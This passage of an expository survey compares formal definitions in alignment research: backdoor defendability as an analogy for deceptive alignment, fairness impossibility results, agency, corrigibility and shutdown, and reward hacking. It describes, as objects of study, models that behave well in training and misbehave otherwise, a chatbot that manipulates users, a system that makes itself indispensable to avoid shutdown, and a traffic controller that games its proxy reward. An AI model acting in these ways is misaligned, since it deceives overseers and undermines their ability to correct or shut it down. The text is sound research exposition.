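The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger. If the functions are those that output 1 on exactly one input, an attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an f that outputs 1 only there and an f* that outputs 1 only at some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor instead of adding one. In either case, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 somewhere other than the input it was given, so it could do no better than guess.

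With unlimited computing time, the *VC dimension* of a class almost completely determines whether the class is defendable. This dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class's functions can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. For functions that output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, the dimension is 1, because no such function outputs 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's lowest achievable chance of losing is within constant factors of the VC dimension times ε, until it reaches one half. The VC dimension also determines whether a class is learnable in Leslie Valiant's 1984 sense, which requires the learner to find an approximately correct function from random examples with high probability.

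A high dimension helps the attacker. Suppose, for example, that every pattern is possible on a set of ten inputs, and that ε is 10%. The attacker picks a random pattern for f, then reverses the answer at the trigger to get f*. Whether the defender is given f or f*, it sees a random pattern and a random input, so it can't tell which function it has.

When ε is small enough, the defender can use learning to predict f's output on the suspicious input. It learns from a sample of the function's outputs that is small enough to probably miss the inputs where f* differs from f. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote differs from the function's actual output, the defender flags the input. For a VC dimension of 10 and an ε of one in 100,000, samples of about 20,000 outputs keep the defender's chance of losing to about 0.15%, given enough votes.

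The link weakens when the defender has to be efficient. Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, but Christiano and colleagues show that the converse fails in an idealized model where everyone can consult a random function. Their counterexample is a class of functions that look completely random, so a learner can't predict them. Any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that the class of all reasonably small circuits is not efficiently defendable, because the attacker can obfuscate the program so that the defender can't tell whether it contains a special case for the trigger. Obfuscation also separated the two computational versions of differential privacy.

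For decision trees, a defender may not need to learn anything. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the bits of an input and ends at a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes 30 questions to reach receives about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input needs 30 or more questions is therefore at most about one in a million.

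Suppose f and f* are both trees of this size and give different answers at the trigger. They also differ on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. For these inputs to be rare enough, at least one of the leaves must be deep. Because the trigger is random, it is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in f, so the deep leaf is probably in f*. The defender can count the questions on the path to the leaf and flag the input if there are too many.

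Learnability and defendability have clearly separate motivations, and the definition of defendability doesn't mention learning. The proof linking them is nontrivial, and the efficient versions show that the two could have differed. But nobody proposed them as definitions of the same informal notion, so the link can't show that either captures what people mean by safety from backdoors. It better supports the weaker conclusion that VC dimension is fundamental to both problems, which is similar to Kleene's weaker conclusion about computability.

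Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI cooperates when it detects signs of training and misbehaves otherwise. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which f* misbehaves. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed because nothing forces a deceptive model to work with a randomly chosen trigger. Any misbehaviour would come from the model's design and training data. They also find learning-based defences unsatisfying here, since a similar learning process is supposed to have produced the deception.

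A defence that inspects how the model reaches its answer, such as one that counts the questions in a decision tree, might transfer better. It could look for the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training. Christiano and colleagues had few examples of such defences and suggested changing the game to tell the defender more about how the model was made.

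## Alignment concepts whose definitions still disagree

The theorems in the previous section mostly connect definitions of different things, such as learnability and protection against backdoors. When several people try to define the same alignment concept, their definitions usually classify some systems differently.

Definitions of an alignment concept may disagree for at least three reasons. A definition may be *immature*, in which case the people who proposed it will want to repair it once they see the counterexample, as Micali and colleagues did after the all-zero message. The word may cover *distinct concepts*, in which case both sides will keep their definitions after seeing the counterexample, and a single system can often satisfy both. Or there may be a *conflict of aims*, where people want both properties but almost no system can have both. The clearest example of this is in algorithmic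 fairness.

### A proved conflict in algorithmic fairness

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported on COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, then proved that software can't generally be fair in both senses.

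Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend. In both groups, the software flags 80% of the future reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend. In group A, it flags 500 people, of whom 400 will reoffend. The other 100 are 20% of the people in group A who won't reoffend. In group B, it flags 200 people, of whom 160 will reoffend. The other 40 are 5% of the people in group B who won't reoffend, so someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

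Chouldechova's formula gives the general relationship. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and d the share of reoffenders the software flags, then

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × d.

If v and d are the same for two groups but p differs, the false-alarm rates must differ too, unless the software makes no false alarms or catches nobody.

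Kleinberg and his co-authors proved a similar result for software that gives each person a probability of reoffending. They required the probabilities to be accurate within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. They also required reoffenders to have the same average score x in both groups, and everyone else to have the same average score y. If a fraction p of a group reoffends, accuracy makes the group's average score equal to p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, or p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. Two groups with different values of p can both satisfy this only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction.

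A better definition can't remove this conflict, because each requirement addresses a reasonable complaint and someone has to decide which complaint matters more.

### Agents and goal-directed systems

Many warnings about advanced AI concern systems that pursue goals, so it matters which systems do. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the lack of an agreed definition of "agent" to at least 1995, when Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings complained about it. Three more recent formal definitions disagree with one another, even though all three draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in treating a system as having goals when this helps us predict what it does.

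Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. In one it is an agent that pursues some goal, and in the other it is a device that follows a mechanical rule. Let G be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over possible goals, and D its probability averaged over possible rules. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

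Pr[agent | behaviour] = G/(G + D).

In one test, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about four in a billion. When it went straight to a balloon, the probability was about 99.9%. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule.

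*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right, and ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse ended up on the wrong side 75% of the time, going right would get the cheese only 30% of the time. A mouse that learned of the change and switched to going left would be an agent under this definition.

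The two definitions disagree about whether a trained network is an agent once its weights are fixed. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the part of the Go program AlphaGo that chooses moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its play well. But if the rules changed so that the winning player lost, the network would keep playing as before, so under the causal definition it isn't an agent, although the process that trained it is. Likewise, a thermostat isn't an agent under this definition, but its designers are, because they would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms.

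The definitions also disagree in the opposite direction. A mouse that makes a single left-or-right choice can pass the causal test, but one choice is too little behaviour for a goal to explain better than a rule. Kenton and colleagues also object that looking only at actual behaviour could classify a rock that happens to block a pipe as an agent that wants to stop the water. This objection seems weaker, because a very short mechanical rule, "it stays where it is", explains the rock's behaviour.

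MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They take a possible goal and, for each level of success, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. They use the best of these as a model to predict what the system actually does. For a single decision with k options, the score is

average of ln(probability the model gave to the chosen option) − ln(1/k).

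Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives that choice a probability of 80%, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

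The table compares the definitions on three systems. The scores follow from assuming that the rock can be either blocking or not blocking, and that the mouse always makes the better choice.

| System | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Go network | Agent | Not an agent without its training process | Positive score for winning |
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | Disputed | Not an agent | 0.69 for stopping the water |
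| Mouse that makes one choice and would adapt | Too little behaviour to tell | Agent | 0.69 for getting the cheese |

Some of this disagreement is a sign of immaturity. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the causal definition, found that its result can depend on how someone draws the diagram. The causal test needs special variables that represent how the world works, such as how slippery the ice is. The test detects an agent when the mouse diagram includes these variables but not when the same model is drawn without them, whereas the score is the same for both diagrams.

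The score has its own problems, which its inventors acknowledge. As with expected utility, any consistent behaviour perfectly fits some goal, so the score is not very informative unless someone chooses a sensible goal. It also depends on how hard the goal is. In a test on a small grid, an optimal policy for reaching a single square scored 37.8, while an optimal policy for reaching any of four squares scored 18.9, because more policies succeed at an easier task.

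Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their test recovers exactly the decisions and goals in a game theorist's description of the same system. This gives limited support to the definition, because one of the assumptions is that only decisions adapt in the way the test detects. Without that assumption, the test could wrongly identify something else as a decision.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, which is a set of arbitrary choices. An observer must choose the system's boundary, which variables could be the source of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and what counts as adapting. For example, a policy that maps each input to a fixed action adapts if adapting means that its output depends on its input, but not if it means that the mapping itself changes.

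The definitions differ on the Go network because of that last choice. This favours the explanation that "agent" covers distinct concepts. Someone who wants to predict what a deployed network will do has reason to prefer a different frame from someone who wants to know what its training process was selecting for. However, Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and almost any disagreement could be attributed to a difference in frames. The two drawings of the mouse don't serve different purposes, so in that case it seems better to repair the definition.

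### Corrigibility

A system is *corrigible*, roughly, if it accepts correction and shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote four criteria that Nate Soares and his co-authors proposed in 2015. A corrigible system at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It also preserves people's ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates other systems.

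Carey and Everitt formalize a simpler case with a single possible request to shut down. Let H = 0 mean that the human makes the request, S = 0 that the system and anything it has created shut down, and U the human's utility, where 0 is neutral. A system is *shutdown instructable* if it satisfies three conditions:

- *Obedience*: the system shuts down if the human requests it, even in situations where the human wouldn't normally do so. In symbols, Pr[S = 0 | do(H = 0)] = 1, where "do" means that someone sets H to 0 from outside.
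- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect to be better off with it.
- *Caution*: the expected value of U if the system shuts down is at least 0.

Caution prevents the system from making itself indispensable. If it arranges for shutdown to cause the human 10 units of harm and continued operation only 5, even a vigilant human will let it run.

A weaker condition, *shutdown alignment*, requires the system to shut down whenever the human should expect to be better off if it does, whether or not they ask. Every shutdown instructable system is shutdown aligned, because a vigilant human asks for every shutdown they need and the system obeys. The converse is false. Suppose a chatbot's user is equally likely to enjoy or dislike talking to it, and gets a utility of 1 or −1 from the conversation. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate the user and stops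 when asked, the user's expected utility is 1/2. A second chatbot tricks the user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. The user's expected utility is still 1/2 and the chatbot is shutdown aligned, but people wouldn't ordinarily call it corrigible.

The difference shows if the user changes their mind. Alexander Turner suggested that people want corrigible systems because they are *non-obstructive*, meaning that people would do at least as well with the system running as with it shut down, even if their values were different. Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to make a system non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt proved a version of this idea, showing that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the human's values and behaviour that doesn't make them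 less vigilant.

In one direction, a vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and the system obeys, so on average the human does no worse than with shutdown. In the other direction, if the system might ignore a request, we can imagine a human who would find being ignored so terrible that shutdown would be better for them. The manipulative chatbot fails in this way if the user comes to care only about being obeyed.

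This equivalence is moderately good evidence that the formalization is correct, by the tests used earlier for encryption and privacy. Turner and Dennis made their suggestions before anyone had proved the equivalence, and the proof is not entirely trivial. But the theorem requires that changes preserve vigilance, and both definitions assume that a utility function can represent a human's interests. The equivalence also leaves out caution, so a system that has made itself indispensable can still count as non-obstructive.

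The formal definition also differs from the criteria that inspired it. Carey and Everitt point out that a shutdown instructable system could cure cancer but violate the criterion against manipulation by manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as those people were better off overall. Conversely, an honest system might meet all four criteria while its user falls asleep and misses the moment to turn it off. That system isn't shutdown instructable, because instructability depends on both the system and the human.

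Two other approaches build corrigibility into what a system prefers. Elliott Thornley proposes using the preferential gaps he defended in his criticism of the coherence theorems. His agent would have preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between futures in which it runs for different lengths of time. It wouldn't pay to block its off switch, because paying would leave it worse off whatever the length of its run, and it doesn't care about running longer.

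*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the system five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the assigned task. Such a system can have complete preferences. It prefers an obedient shutdown to a longer run in which it disobeys, whereas Thornley's agent has no preference between the two.

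Neither approach guarantees shutdown instructability. If flattery made a chatbot better at its task however long the conversation lasted, Thornley's agent would flatter its user, even if the user became too charmed to notice that they should stop. Nayebi's system would tell the truth, but the user might not listen. Both chatbots would fail the vigilance condition. Conversely, a shutdown-instructable system can still prefer to run longer when nobody has asked it to stop, a preference that Thornley's condition rules out.

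The definitions disagree partly because the field is immature. In 2023 Carey and Everitt reported that no algorithm made systems accept correction in all the plausible toy examples. One method, *utility indifference*, compensates a system for being shut down so that it neither seeks nor avoids shutdown. But the system still has no reason to avoid building other systems that ignore the off switch. The definitions also disagree because they describe distinct concepts, which may concern what a system does, what it intends, or whether people remain in control.

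Obeying people can also conflict with doing what is best for them. If someone asks for a shutdown by mistake, an obedient system would stop, but a system that served their interests would continue. In another method, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a system tries to learn what a human wants and then provide it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that such a system has an incentive to obey a human who always gives the best instruction. It may ignore instructions from a less rational human. As with fairness, the conflict disappears in a special case that is rare in practice, here a human who makes no mistakes.

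### Reward hacking

AI developers often train a system on a *proxy* reward because they can't measure the true reward, which is what they want. The system is *reward hacking* when it does well on the proxy and badly on the true reward.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it by comparing how the two rewards rank policies. Write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for the average rewards of a policy π. The pair of rewards is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ such that

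J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

If a proxy is unhackable, switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, such as the behaviour of human drivers. They require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward under that policy, since otherwise nobody would have had a reason to choose it. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy:

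J_true(π) < J_true(π_ref).

In one of their examples, a traffic controller learns to make cars stop indefinitely on motorway ramps, which human drivers rarely do. The table below gives a simplified version with invented numbers.

| What a car does at the ramp | Share of human drivers | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges smoothly | 50% | 6 | 6 |
| Merges abruptly | 49% | 4 | 4 |
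| Stops indefinitely | 1% | 10 | 0 |

Human drivers average 5.06 on the proxy and 4.96 on the true reward, and the correlation between the two is 0.60. The policy with the highest proxy reward makes every car stop, which scores 10 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward and is reward hacking by either definition.

If a safety rule lets the controller stop at most 10% of cars, the best policy for the proxy stops 10% and merges the other 90% smoothly. It scores 6.4 on the proxy and 5.4 on the true reward. Human drivers score lower on both, so this is not reward hacking under the correlation-based definition. But merging every car smoothly would score 6 on both. Switching from that policy to the one with stops raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair.

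If a policy beats the reference policy on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward, the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair on any set that contains both policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a set that contains only a reference policy and a policy optimized for the proxy. On such a set, the two definitions nearly coincide. The main difference is that Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation-based definition excludes proxies that were bad from the start. For example, a proxy that is always the negative of the true reward is hackable, but optimizing it isn't reward hacking under their definition.

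The ordering-based definition is extremely strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose any randomized policy, two rewards that don't rank all policies identically can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. A proxy can fail even if it ranks every action correctly. Suppose the proxy gives 10 for merging smoothly, 4 for merging abruptly and 0 for stopping, and the true rewards are still 6, 4 and 0. A policy that merges half the cars smoothly and stops the other half averages 5 on the proxy and 3 on the true reward. Merging every car abruptly scores 4 on both, so the mixed policy is better on the proxy but worse on the true reward.

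The correlation-based definition allows useful guarantees for imperfect proxies. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a new policy improves the true reward. The bound guarantees an improvement if the gain in proxy reward exceeds

σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy and χ² measures how far the new policy departs from it. In this example, χ² is the sum of p²/q over the three actions, minus 1, where p is an action's share under the new policy and q its share among human drivers. For the policy that stops 10% of cars, χ² is 1.62 and the threshold is about 1.13. The proxy gain is 6.4 − 5.06 = 1.34, so the true reward must improve. For the policy that stops every car, the gain is 4.94 but the threshold is about 8.9, so there is no guarantee.

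These results mostly suggest that the two definitions describe different concepts. The ordering-based definition is about whether a proxy is safe no matter how a system optimizes it, while the correlation-based one is about whether a particular policy has made things worse. The second question is easier to work with, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) already builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' framework.

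But whether a policy counts as reward hacking under this definition depends on the reference policy. Suppose the human drivers were more careful, so that 90% merged smoothly, 9% merged abruptly and 1% stopped. Their average true reward would be 5.76, and the proxy would still correlate positively with the true reward, at about 0.15. The policy that stops 10% of cars would still score 5.4, but it would now count as reward hacking.

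The strict definition also exposes a conflict between two of developers' aims. They want a proxy that is simpler than everything they care about and safe under any amount of optimization. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose any randomized policy, no useful proxy has both properties unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.
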